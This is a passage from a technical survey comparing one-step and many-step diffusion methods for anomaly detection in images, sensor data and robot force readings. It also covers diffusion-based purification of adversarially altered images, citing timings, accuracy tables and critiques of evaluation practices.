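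| Squared error of the noise estimate | 1 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 49.2 |
| Angle of the noise estimate | 1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 50.4 |

This is stronger evidence against reconstruction than the comparisons on small photographs, because all three methods used the same network and features. The angle's AP also depended less on the noise level. At t = 1 on the first set of images, it was still 86.7, while the AP of squared error fell to 78.9 and that of reconstruction to 52.5.

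An operator can trade accuracy for speed by changing the number of levels. On the first set of road images, the full detector's AP was 86.1 with 5 levels, 87.9 with 10 and 89.1 with 25. According to Galesso and colleagues, five levels take about as long as earlier methods. The detector that needed the least computation in their comparison used little more than one pass of its segmentation network and had an AP of 78.5.

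DOoD has trouble with small objects because its patches are coarser than the pixels of the original image. In a test with small items lost on the road, it flagged 28% to 30% of normal pixels when set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones, while the best comparable method flagged 9%. Drivers would want the check to find such objects, so a car would need finer features or a second detector for them.

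## Monitoring sensors and robots with one denoising step

A monitor has to finish checking one window of readings before the next is due, so the time it has depends on how often windows start. Gong, Du and You (2025), in *Diffuse to Detect*, prepared drone flight records with 50 readings a second. At that rate, a monitor that checked a new window after every reading would have 20 milliseconds for each check. If it waited for 96 new readings, it would have almost two seconds, but a fault that began just after a check would go unnoticed for that long. A faster check is therefore useful mainly because the monitor can run it more often. On a plant with one reading a second, a check that takes a tenth of a second is fast enough to run after every reading.

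### One network, run both ways

Boudaghi, Nemati and Zare (2026), in *FirstDiff*, ran the same trained network as a full reconstruction and as a one-step check, so differences between the two don't come from training. The network is a transformer that learned from normal windows of 96 readings, each covering all the sensors. The one-step check works as follows:

1. It adds noise to the window at the highest level, which is t = 100 here instead of the usual 1,000.
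2. The network makes its first noise prediction, and the denoising stops there.
3. The check splits the prediction into 96 lists, one for each moment in the window, with one number per sensor.
4. It measures how far each list is from the predictions for normal windows, and flags the moment if the distance passes a threshold.

The first prediction is probably so informative because the input still contains much of the original, even at the highest noise level. If β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over only 100 steps, the original still has a weight of about 0.60 at the last step, where the input would normally be almost pure noise.

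The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the sensors normally vary together:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the list of predictions for one moment, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such lists over normal validation windows. Suppose two sensors' predictions each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point's is larger because the two values normally rise and fall together, and at that point they don't.

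On an RTX 4090 graphics processor, the one-step check took about 1.23 milliseconds per window (the figures for the five datasets average 1.25), and the full reconstruction took 99.74 milliseconds. Three earlier diffusion detectors for sensor data, ImDiffusion, DiffAD and GAD, took 205, 268 and 373 milliseconds. Checking after every reading at 50 readings a second would leave 20 milliseconds per check, and only the one-step version would be fast enough.

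### How accurate the first prediction is

The table shows F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged readings that are abnormal) and recall (the share of abnormal readings that the check flags). A perfect score is 1. The combined version flags a reading if either of the other two does.

| Dataset | One step | Full reconstruction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMD (server machines) | 0.815 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
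| PSM (eBay servers) | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.983 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.942 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.967 | 0.895 | 0.966 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.963 | 0.769 | 0.880 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.883 | 0.935 |

One step beats the full reconstruction on four of the five datasets. Combining the two adds little on average and hurts performance on SMAP, presumably because the combination keeps the false alarms of both. The extra time is better used to apply two different distance measures to the same single prediction, which gave Boudaghi and colleagues a slightly higher average of 0.937.

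The combined result on SMD is odd. Nearly a fifth of the readings that the one-step version flagged there were normal, and a rule that flags a reading when either method does would keep all of those false alarms, yet the combination scored exactly the same as reconstruction alone. Perhaps Boudaghi and colleagues set new thresholds for the combination.

Many papers on sensor data score detectors with point adjustment, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Under this rule, a detector that flags one reading in a fault of 1,000 readings has a recall of 100% instead of 0.1%. Boudaghi and colleagues define F1 in the usual way but don't say whether they adjusted the predictions first.

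The paper's figures suggest that it used point adjustment. The SWaT test data has about 54,600 abnormal readings, so a recall of 97.96% means that the check missed about 1,100 of them. The check took 110 readings on average to detect an anomaly after it began. Without point adjustment, those readings would count as missed, so 1,100 missed readings would allow for only about ten anomalies, but SWaT contains about three dozen attacks.

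If so, the comparison between one step and full reconstruction is less certain than it looks. Point adjustment counts a whole fault as detected if the anomaly score is high enough at any point in it, which favours a score that fluctuates. In *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Obata, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that this rule overstates performance, and they rely mainly on stricter measures. On the SMD dataset, they measured range-based F-scores of 0.196 for ImDiffusion and 0.157 for DiffAD, while Boudaghi and colleagues list F1 scores of 0.818 and 0.636. These measures aren't directly comparable, but an F1 above 0.9 doesn't mean that the check finds 90% of abnormal readings.

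The one-step check had the shortest detection delay of 13 detectors on two datasets, at 26 readings on PSM and 110 on SWaT. These delays don't include the wait for a window to fill. The test windows didn't overlap, so the check couldn't score the first reading in a window until 95 more had arrived.

### Keeping the reconstruction but taking fewer steps

*NV-Tesseract-AD* (Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector from the chip maker NVIDIA that still reconstructs its input. It replaces half the readings in a window of 100 with noise, then rebuilds them using the other half as clean context. Training used 1,000 noise levels, but the detector takes only 25 steps because it uses a sampler called DPM-Solver++.

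DPM-Solver++ improves on DDIM by anticipating how the network's output will change during a step. DDIM uses the current direct guess x̂_0 for the whole step, although the guess improves as the noise falls. In its common second-order form, DPM-Solver++ replaces x̂_0 with an extrapolation from the last two guesses. If the steps are equal in size on the sampler's own scale, the logarithm of √ᾱ_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t), the replacement is

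1.5 × current guess − 0.5 × previous guess

The sampler already has the previous guess, so this takes no further network evaluations. It allows longer steps for the same error.

Gautam and colleagues report that the time per window fell from about 500 milliseconds to about 12. They rebuild each window eight times from different random noise and take the median, but they don't say whether the 12 milliseconds covers all eight rebuilds. Both timings work out to about half a millisecond per step, as expected for a single rebuild. Eight rebuilds run one after another would take about 96 milliseconds, too long for a drone monitor that checks after every reading, 50 times a second. Run in a single batch, they might take little more than 12 milliseconds, because eight windows of 100 readings are a small load for an A100. Rebuilding both halves of the window would double the work.

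Whole test runs sped up much less. On three datasets, they were 4.0 to 5.7 times as fast with one process and 2.1 to 2.8 times with several. Gautam and colleagues attribute the difference to reading and writing data and to the effects of parallel processing. If the denoising itself became 40 times faster, other work must take up about nine-tenths of the remaining time in the single-process runs, so an even faster sampler would shorten those runs only slightly.

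The new sampler also changed the reconstruction errors enough to affect the alarms. On a wafer-manufacturing dataset, F1 was 0.109 with the 1,000-step sampler and either 0.117 or 0.092 with the 25-step sampler, depending on how many processes ran. The best F1 achievable at any threshold rose slightly in all three tests, so the 25-step sampler didn't make the errors less informative. But an operator who changes the sampler has to reset the threshold.

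These F1 scores are very low. Gautam and colleagues mainly blame the automatic choice of threshold rather than the reconstruction. That explanation seems incomplete, because on part of their main test data even a threshold chosen with the correct answers gave only 0.244. Their best results on other datasets are far higher, up to 0.984, but those scores use point adjustment.

### Ten tests at once on a robot arm

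A robot that is pushing against a stuck part needs to stop quickly. In *AnoF-Diff*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for a robot arm that places a bottle, pries apart nailed planks, fits a socket wrench onto a nut and tightens the nut. The arm measures the forces and torques (twisting forces) at its end.

The monitor makes ten copies of the latest window and adds a different amount of noise to each, from t = 1 to t = 90. It adds noise only to the force readings and leaves the gripper's position clean, so the network learns which forces are normal for that position. Each copy then goes through one denoising step, D, from level t to t − 1. As in the road-scene detector DOoD, the monitor compares the result with the correct answer, which here is f_{t−1}, the forces at the lower noise level:

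anomaly score = average of ‖f_{t−1} − D(f_t)‖ over the ten levels

If the score passes the threshold, the robot stops.

All ten copies run in one batch, which took 2.3 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, compared with 193.6 milliseconds for full denoising in 100 steps. The delay fell by a factor of 84, while the number of network evaluations fell only by a factor of 10. A single robot gets the full reduction in delay, but a processor already busy with many robots might save only about 90% of its computation.

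| Task | AUROC, 100 steps | AUROC, ten parallel steps | F1, 100 steps | F1, ten parallel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a bottle | 0.984 | 0.967 | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| Prying planks | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Fitting a socket | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.786 | 0.862 |
| Tightening a nut | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.917 |

The parallel version did slightly worse on two tasks and much better at fitting the socket. Normal data for that task includes many failed attempts, so several quite different force patterns count as normal. Lin and colleagues suggest that a long chain can start from one normal pattern and end at another, which makes a normal window look abnormal. A single step can't move far enough to cause this problem, which also arises with the two parallel sheets in the proof by Javid and colleagues.

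Choosing which readings to add noise to mattered more than the number of steps. When Lin and colleagues added noise to the position as well, the AUROC of the full 100-step version fell from 0.909 to 0.626 for fitting the socket and from 0.971 to 0.565 for tightening the nut.

The F1 scores make the monitor look better than it is. Because 60% of the test windows were abnormal, flagging every window would give an F1 of 0.75. The threshold was also only half a standard deviation above the average error on normal windows, so it would flag roughly 30% of normal windows if the errors followed a bell curve. Stopping the robot that often would be impractical. For live runs, Lin and colleagues instead set the threshold at the highest error from three normal runs. They also warn that their robot's control program was simple, and that a more complex one might produce more varied normal data and subtler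 faults.

### Video and factory images

*Autoregressive Denoising Score Matching is a Good Video Anomaly Detector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast detector that uses more than one denoising step. It looks for events such as fights or jaywalking in sequences of eight frames, cropped around each person or object. It adds a little noise, takes the network's score, makes a one-jump reconstruction, then adds more noise to that reconstruction and repeats, over 20 noise levels. Each round depends on the last, so the rounds have to run in order.

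Zhang and colleagues report that their detector takes less than 20 milliseconds per sequence, or 50 frames a second. With the separate network that finds the objects, it runs at about 35 frames a second, while security cameras typically record about 30. If the 20 milliseconds cover all 20 rounds, each round takes under a millisecond, which is very fast for a network with 130 million parameters. The detector processes each object separately, so a crowded street would take more computation than an empty one.

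The extra rounds improved accuracy. On the ShanghaiTech videos, scoring the noisy frames without feeding reconstructions back gave an average per-video AUROC of 0.785. Feeding each reconstruction into the next round raised it to 0.841, and also comparing the reconstructions with the original frames raised it to 0.899. The comparison catches anomalous events that sit on a small peak of the density, where a small score makes them look normal. Adding information about the scene and movement brought the full detector to 0.932.

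*One-Step Diffusion with Inverse Residual Fields for Unsupervised Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OSD-IRF, a detector for factory images that runs the diffusion network only once. It extracts features with EfficientNet, scales them as if for t = 500 without adding the random noise, and uses the network to predict noise at each position. A large prediction suggests a defect there. OSD-IRF handled 133 images a second on the standard MVTec-AD collection, compared with 88 for InvAD, an earlier detector that follows the path to noise. Across three datasets, OSD-IRF was 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as InvAD, though Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as roughly twofold. Both detectors had an AUROC of 0.990 for finding defective images in MVTec-AD.

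### Why the gains differ so much

The speed-up depends on how many steps the older method took and on how much other work both methods do:

speed-up = (F + N·c) / (F + n·c)

Here F is the time for everything except denoising, c is the time for one pass through the diffusion network, and N and n are the old and new numbers of sequential passes.

| New method | Compared with | Passes in sequence | Time per input | Speed-up |
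|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstDiff, one step | Its own full reconstruction | 100 → 1 | 99.7 → 1.25 ms | 80 |
| AnoF-Diff, parallel | Its own full denoising | 100 → 1 | 193.6 → 2.3 ms | 84 |
| NV-Tesseract-AD | Its own 1,000-step sampler | 1,000 → 25 | 500 → 12 ms | about 40 |
| OSD-IRF, on MVTec-AD | InvAD | 2 or 3 → 1 | 11.4 → 7.5 ms | 1.5 |

FirstDiff does little besides denoising. A pass takes about 1 millisecond and the rest about a quarter of a millisecond, so removing 99 of 100 passes makes it 80 times as fast. OSD-IRF had fewer passes to remove, because the rival it started from needed only two or three. If the two detectors differ only in the number of passes, then F, the time spent outside the passes, is between 3.7 and 5.6 milliseconds, or half to three-quarters of OSD-IRF's total. The encoder probably accounts for much of that. Even if the diffusion network took no time, OSD-IRF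 could then process at most about 270 images a second. It is still more than 1,000 times as fast as DiAD, an older reconstruction detector that takes ten seconds per image.

A one-step detector can also be slower than one with more steps if its network is larger or its encoder takes longer. OmiAD, which uses distillation to denoise in one step, processed only 39 images a second in the same comparison.

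### When one step is enough

FirstDiff's weak result on SMD might seem to show that some faults need the full chain. But the first prediction contains more information than the Mahalanobis test uses. The check can also compare the prediction with the noise ε that it really added. Writing the noising formula once with the true noise and once with the predicted noise, and subtracting, gives

x̂_0 − x_0 = [√(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t] · (ε − ε_θ(x_t, t))

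The error in the predicted noise is therefore the error of the one-jump reconstruction multiplied by a constant. Using this error instead of the Mahalanobis distance raised F1 on SMD from 0.815 to 0.890, close to the 0.905 of the full reconstruction. (Boudaghi and colleagues write that their best one-step result on SMD was 0.835, but their table includes the 0.890.) On SWaT, the same change lowered F1 from 0.967 to 0.904. An operator without examples of real faults would have trouble choosing between the two measures.

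One step should be enough when a fault pushes readings far from their usual values, or breaks the usual relation between sensors, within a single window. An engine failure on a drone does both. Gong and colleagues use one evaluation at the lowest noise level, the opposite of FirstDiff's choice, and their better version had an F1 of 0.990 on one set of real flights and 0.965 on another. They report no false alarms on the first set, although their average precision there was 0.991. Boudaghi and colleagues tried several noise levels and found that accuracy hardly changed. The noise level may matter less for sensor data than for the image detectors.

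Faults in the shape of a signal are harder to detect. For example, one beat in a heartbeat recording may have the wrong shape even though every value is in the normal range. Noise can hide such a detail, and then neither one denoising step nor a long chain of them can recover it. Obata and colleagues tested an ordinary diffusion reconstruction on the UCR archive, which contains many such anomalies. The reconstruction's highest anomaly score was in the right place in only 11% of the recordings.

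Their own detector, AnomalyFilter, found the right place in 40% of cases. In training, it adds noise to only some of the readings, so the network learns to leave clean readings alone. In use, it adds no noise, and the denoising steps should remove only what looks abnormal. The error on abnormal stretches was 13.9 times the error on normal ones, compared with 2.1 times for ordinary reconstruction. Both changes were needed to reach 40%, since leaving out the noise in use gave 27% on its own and the change in training gave 10% on its own.

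This is the best evidence here for keeping a full reconstruction, but it isn't conclusive. A denoising autoencoder with the same network design, which rebuilds the window in a single pass, located the anomaly in 39% of the UCR recordings. AnomalyFilter had a clearer lead on other datasets. Neither Obata et al. nor Boudaghi et al. compared the two approaches directly, so it isn't known how well FirstDiff would detect faults of shape.

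More denoising steps don't help detect a slow drift that lasts much longer than the window, because every reading in the window may look normal. A longer window or a second monitor on hourly averages would be a better use of the computation.

### Showing an operator where the fault is

An alarm is more useful if it also shows which part has failed. A reconstruction does this because it gives an error for every sensor at every moment. FirstDiff's Mahalanobis distance combines all the sensors into one number for each moment, so it shows when the fault happened but not which sensor to look at.

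This doesn't require a full chain, however. The one-jump reconstruction from the same single pass is blurred, but it also gives an error for every sensor. In factory images, OSD-IRF used one pass and located defects better than InvAD, with a pixel-level average precision of 54.3% on MVTec-AD compared with 46.5%.

Gong and colleagues offer another kind of explanation. Their network learns how strongly the drone's sensors depend on one another, and these connections change when something fails. After an engine failure, the connections from the control outputs to wind and speed became stronger, while those from the motion sensor to the navigation readings became weaker. These changes show which parts of the drone are reacting, but the part that reacts most may not be the one that failed.

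If an operator wants the sharper picture from a full reconstruction, the monitor needs to produce one only after an alarm. With FirstDiff's network, that would take a tenth of a second, and the robot or pump could already be stopping during that time.

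## Cleaning adversarial images before they are classified

Purification adds noise to an image that someone may have altered, denoises it, and passes the result to a classifier, which should then name the object correctly despite the alteration. This is harder than raising an alarm, which is all a robot needs if it can simply stop, and which often takes only one denoising step. Because the classifier needs an image, an anomaly score that takes little compute can't replace the denoising. Researchers have instead tried to produce the image in fewer steps.

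### Why the output has to be an image

An anomaly score only lets a system reject an input. A website can refuse a suspicious upload, but a car still has to recognise an altered stop sign. The score may also fail to detect the alterations, because they are tiny. Tests on CIFAR-10 photographs usually let an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

Noise hides such small changes. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this in a method called DiffPure. At t = 100, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels, five times the largest change the attacker can make. They prove that adding noise makes clean and altered images harder to tell apart:

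∂/∂t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

Here p_t and q_t are the distributions of clean and altered images after noising to level t, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are.

DiffPure has to remove the noise it adds before the image is classified, because an ordinary classifier learned from clean images and can't reliably classify noisy ones. It must add enough noise to obscure the adversarial alteration, but not so much that the object is lost too.

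### How long DiffPure takes

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model without retraining it and takes one denoising step for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, with t = 100, its clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right) was 89.0%, and its robust accuracy (the same share for altered images) was 70.6%. The best comparable classifier trained on altered images, without extra training data, had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. On ImageNet, with t = 150 and a standard ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 67.8% and a robust accuracy of 40.9%.

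The table shows the time for one image on a V100 GPU. The last column comes from *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reports new timings for DiffPure.

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues | ImageNet, Nie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 0.055 s | 0.062 s | 0.006 s |
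| t = 1 | – | – | 0.140 s |
| t = 50 | 5.12 s | 5.58 s | 3.056 s |
| t = 100 | 10.56 s | 11.13 s | 5.770 s |
| t = 150 | 15.36 s | 17.14 s | 8.648 s |

The delay grows almost linearly with the noise level, by about 0.1 seconds per step in the original measurements and just under 0.06 seconds in the later ones. Both groups used the same type of GPU and the same classifier design, so the difference probably comes from software or settings.

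The later times are shorter, but at t = 150 purification multiplied the total time by about 1,440, compared with 278 in the original measurements. The multiple grew because the classifier on its own ran nine times faster in the later measurements, so the time in seconds is a better guide.

The ImageNet images have 64 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 images but took only about 12% longer to purify. The comparison is inexact because each dataset has a different diffusion network, but a single small image probably leaves most of the GPU idle. If so, an operator could get much higher throughput by purifying many small images in one batch.

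Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as unsuitable for real-time tasks. They expected faster samplers to help, but left that to later work.

At every denoising step, Zhang and colleagues' method, COUP, also adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident. This preserves details needed for classification, but at t = 100 it raised the time from 5.8 to 7.7 seconds. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.0%, and robust accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. COUP also denoises the input without first adding noise, which saves almost no time.

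### Retraining the model and cutting the steps

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise, not an attacker's changes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, retrained the model to remove both. Their training images contain an alteration ε_a that shrinks as the noise level falls:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε + c_t · ε_a

c_t = ᾱ_T (1 − ᾱ_t) / [√ᾱ_t (1 − ᾱ_T)]

Purification starts at level T, here 100. The weight of the alteration, c_t, falls from about 0.95 at t = 100 to about 0.26 at t = 50 and 0 at t = 0. The network therefore learns a path from a noisy altered image to the clean original. Retraining took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and left the classifier unchanged. A purifier trained with one classifier worked almost as well with another of the same family.

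Li and colleagues then tested how many denoising steps purification needs. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, including the time per image on an RTX 3090 GPU. Without purification, the classifier had 97.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

| Model and sampler | Steps | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, random sampler | 100 | 4.42 s | 90.5% | 45.8% |
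| DiffPure, random sampler | 5 | 0.25 s | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| DiffPure, DDIM | 100 | 4.42 s | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| DiffPure, DDIM | 5 | 0.25 s | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DiffPure, DDIM | 1 | 0.06 s | 92.3% | 43.0% |
| ADBM, DDIM | 5 | 0.25 s | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| ADBM, DDIM | 1 | 0.06 s | 91.5% | 45.7% |

These figures are comparable because they all use the same GPU, images and test strength. DiffPure's robust accuracy is far below the original 70.6% because Li and colleagues tested it more thoroughly.

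Most of the speed-up needs no retraining. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, the original model did as well in one step as in 100 and ran 74 times faster. This is plausible because the one-jump guess is still fairly sharp at t = 100. ADBM's retraining raised robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly a point. Results varied by around 2 points between test runs, so the gain with a single step is modest.

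The original argument for a long chain was that its randomness protects the classifier. Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 70.6% with the random sampler and 39.9% with a deterministic one. In the later tests with 100 steps, the gap was less than 5 points. The random sampler also fails when it takes few steps, so an operator who uses it has to accept the long delay.

The starting noise level no longer affects the delay, but it still affects accuracy. With five DDIM steps, raising it from t = 100 to t = 150 increased DiffPure's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

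Purification also makes the classifier worse on normal images, which usually far outnumber altered ones. With ADBM's single step, 5.5% of normal images go from right to wrong, while 45.7% of altered ones go from wrong to right. The total number of correct answers rises only if altered images make up more than about 11% of the input. An error caused by an attacker can do much more harm than an ordinary one, so purification may be worthwhile well below that share. But the loss of accuracy on normal images is a good reason to purify only images flagged by a check that needs less computation.

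The attackers in these tests know everything about the system. Against attackers without access to its internals, DiffPure and ADBM both stayed over 90% accurate in all four of Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

A classifier trained on altered images needs no purification and adds no delay. The best one in Li and colleagues' comparison had a clean accuracy of 93.3% and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, both higher than ADBM's. However, that robust accuracy was for the kind of alteration it had trained on. On two other kinds, it scored 8.5% and 29.0%, while ADBM with five steps scored 49.6% and 63.3%. Purification is therefore most useful when the operator can't retrain the classifier or can't predict the attack.

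### Consistency distillation

DDIM's single jump works less well from higher noise levels. Consistency distillation trains a network to make that jump accurately.

A deterministic sampler gives every noisy image exactly one path back to a clean image. Consistency distillation trains a network f to go from any point on a path straight to its clean end. If x_t and x_t′ are two points on the same path, the network should give the same answer for both:

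f(x_t, t) = f(x_t′, t′)

This is the self-consistency condition. A network that returned a grey square for every input would also satisfy it, so the design adds a boundary condition that f must return its input unchanged when almost no noise is left. To satisfy both conditions, f must return the clean end of the path from every point on it.

Training doesn't require running the whole chain. It repeats these steps:

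1. Add noise to a training image.
2. Use the original diffusion model to take one DDIM step to a lower noise level.
3. Run the new network on both versions and adjust it to make the two answers more alike.

The boundary condition fixes the answer at the lowest noise level. Agreement between neighbouring levels then carries the correct answer up to the highest.

The boundary condition causes trouble for purification. An altered image with almost no noise would come back unchanged, with the alteration still in it. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, solved this by scaling the alteration δ together with the noise during training:

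z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (ε + δ)

Here z is a compressed version of the clean image. The alteration disappears as the noise level approaches zero, so the correct answer is always the clean image.

OSCP (One Step Control Purification) starts from Stable Diffusion v1.5. It compresses the input, adds noise to level t = 200, runs the denoising network once and expands the result. It also gives the network an outline of the input, made with an ordinary edge detector, to keep the shapes in place.

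### What one step costs and achieves

The table compares OSCP with DiffPure at t = 100. Lei and colleagues timed both on a GPU that they list as an NVIDIA F40. The third column is DiffPure's time divided by its 100 steps.

| Image size | DiffPure, 100 steps | DiffPure, per step | OSCP, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | about 10 s | 0.10 s | about 0.05 s |
| 512 × 512 | about 27 s | 0.27 s | about 0.1 s |
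| 1,024 × 1,024 | about 145 s | 1.45 s | about 0.5 s |

OSCP takes the same time at every noise level, whereas DiffPure would need 12 minutes for the largest images at t = 500. Lei and colleagues describe OSCP as 100 times faster than conventional methods. Nearly all of that speedup comes from taking one step instead of many. Each OSCP step is only two to three times as fast as a DiffPure step, because OSCP works on compressed images. DiffPure with a single DDIM step should therefore take at most three times as long as OSCP, although it might be less accurate on large images.

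On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, OSCP had a clean accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 80.6% without purification. Its reported robust accuracy of 74.2% is much less certain. The same table gives DiffPure 73.0%, but Nie and colleagues had measured only 40.9% for DiffPure with the same type of classifier and the same limit on the alteration. They got 67.0% when the attack targeted only the classifier and not the purifier, and OSCP's 74.2% apparently comes from tests of that easier kind.

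Lei and colleagues also ran a test that took the purifier into account and allowed larger alterations. In this test, OSCP's robust accuracy was 59.0% with ResNet-50 and 34.1% with a vision transformer, a newer kind of classifier. DiffPure scored 53.8% and 16.6%. Part of OSCP's lead may come from its higher noise level, t = 250 compared with DiffPure's t = 100. Neither set of figures can be compared with ADBM's CIFAR-10 results.

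Robust accuracy depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure and ADBM with five steps on 100 ImageNet categories, using ResNet-50 and the same limit on alterations as OSCP's headline test. Robust accuracy was 22.2% for DiffPure and 25.2% for ADBM, compared with 50.3% for a classifier trained on altered images.

Purification can help a classifier even when it makes an image less like the original. Lei and colleagues compared clean images with their altered and purified versions, and found that the mean squared error of the purified images was about ten times that of the altered ones, for both OSCP and DiffPure. The classifier does better on the purified images because the remaining errors no longer push it towards a wrong answer. A system that needs fine detail, such as one that reads small print or measures a tumour, might do worse on them.

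### Small devices and a later distilled model

The times so far come from desktop or server GPUs. Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) designed LightPure, a purifier for the small computers in drones, robots and cars, and ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano board. LightPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a single pass through a GAN. During training, another network classifies the output as real or generated, and a similarity measure keeps it close to the original.

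Khalili and colleagues report that LightPure is up to 10 times faster than diffusion purifiers and about twice as fast as earlier GAN purifiers, with slightly better accuracy and robustness. Existing diffusion methods took hundreds of milliseconds per image on a mobile device, so LightPure should take tens of milliseconds in the best case. But DiffPure originally took seconds on a much more powerful V100, so the diffusion methods in this comparison must already have used shorter chains or smaller networks. The factor of 10 therefore doesn't describe the gain over the original DiffPure.

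LightPure shows that an operator can drop the diffusion chain and keep only the idea of hiding the alteration under noise. This requires training a purpose-built network, whereas DiffPure works with any suitable diffusion model.

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, August 2025) combines the two training ideas, using consistency distillation on compressed images and ADBM's formula for the shrinking alteration. Like OSCP, it guides the denoising with outlines of the input, but it combines outlines at several scales. It purifies an image in around 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for one-step ADBM and 0.1 seconds for OSCP. The three systems use different networks and image sizes, so these times don't give a reliable ranking.

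On CIFAR-10, DBLP had a clean accuracy of 94.8%, the highest of any purifier in its comparison. The table shows robust accuracy for three ways of limiting the size of the adversarial alteration.

| Limit on the alteration | DiffPure | ADBM | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | 42.2% | 47.7% | 58.4% |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 44.3% | 49.6% | 64.4% |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 60.8% | 63.3% | 59.4% |
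| Average | 49.1% | 53.5% | 60.7% |

Huang and colleagues mark DBLP as the best on all three, but it did worse than DiffPure and ADBM under the straight-line limit. Their figures for DiffPure and ADBM are identical to Li and colleagues', so they evidently didn't rerun those systems. The comparison is fair only if they tested DBLP as hard as Li and colleagues tested the other two.

### What better image generators can add

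Consistency models were first developed to generate images from pure noise in one or a few passes. One-step generators have kept improving, and by 2026 the best nearly matched many-step models in image quality.

Purification has benefited from distillation. Lei and colleagues tested a publicly available fast version of Stable Diffusion as a purifier, without training it to resist adversarial alterations or guiding it with outlines. Its robust accuracy was 72.4% and its clean accuracy 75.0%, compared with 75.0% and 76.8% for the full OSCP system. These figures come from 500 images and the easier kind of test, but the ready-made generator evidently accounted for most of the full system's accuracy. Distillation has also made some detectors of AI-generated images faster.

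A better generator isn't always a better purifier. Lei and colleagues tried another one-step generator, built with trajectory consistency distillation. It had about the same clean accuracy as the consistency model but was generally less robust.

Newer generators may also help less here because purification is easier than generation. A purifier at t = 100 starts from a largely intact image, while a generator has to produce a whole one. OSCP and DBLP both build on the latent consistency model, a 2023 design, so their results don't show how much the generators of 2026 would help. Those generators could only make the output more accurate or each pass faster, since the number of passes can't fall below one.

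Faster passes would still be useful, because a camera that records 30 frames a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds. Even on powerful GPUs, ADBM takes 60 milliseconds and OSCP takes 100. ADBM's denoising network has 104 million parameters because its design comes from image generation, and Li and colleagues leave open how much smaller it could be.

### Does a slow defence also slow down attackers?

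A long chain could in principle help the defender, because an attacker has to run the purifier many times to defeat it. In the strong test by Li and colleagues, attacking a single image with a 100-step chain took 400,000 network evaluations. At 0.044 seconds each, these would take nearly five hours if run one at a time. A one-step chain would require 4,000 evaluations, or about three minutes.

The attack takes 4,000 times as much computation as purifying the image once, whether the chain has one step or 100. A longer chain adds computation for the operator on every image, but for the attacker only on the altered ones. If fewer than one image in 4,000 is altered, the operator uses more computation than the attacker. An attacker can also prepare images in advance, while the operator has to purify each one as it arrives.

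As the DDIM results showed, the extra steps don't protect the classifier from an attacker with enough computing power. Li and colleagues conclude that lengthening the chain to make attacks harder is unlikely to help, because a determined attacker can eventually complete the extra computation.

The same computation usually limits how thoroughly researchers can test the defence. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images, which gives a figure near 70% a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Zhang and colleagues needed about 18 days on two A100 GPUs to test COUP once, so they give no error bars. COUP's lead over DiffPure was 2.4 points, which could be partly due to chance. Li and colleagues didn't have the resources to run experiments on the whole of ImageNet.

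Weak tests overstated the robustness of slow purifiers. According to Li and colleagues, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.3% to 51.1% and then to 45.8% under stronger tests. COUP's 73.1% comes from the same kind of approximate test as DiffPure's original figure, so it would probably fall under stronger tests too.

Shorter chains make thorough testing practical. At 0.044 seconds per evaluation, testing 512 images one evaluation at a time would take about 104 days with 100 steps and 25 hours with one. Batching would shorten both times. With five steps, the strong test takes about as much computation as the benchmark researchers commonly use for ordinary classifiers, so there is little excuse for omitting it.

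## Detecting AI-generated images by reconstruction error

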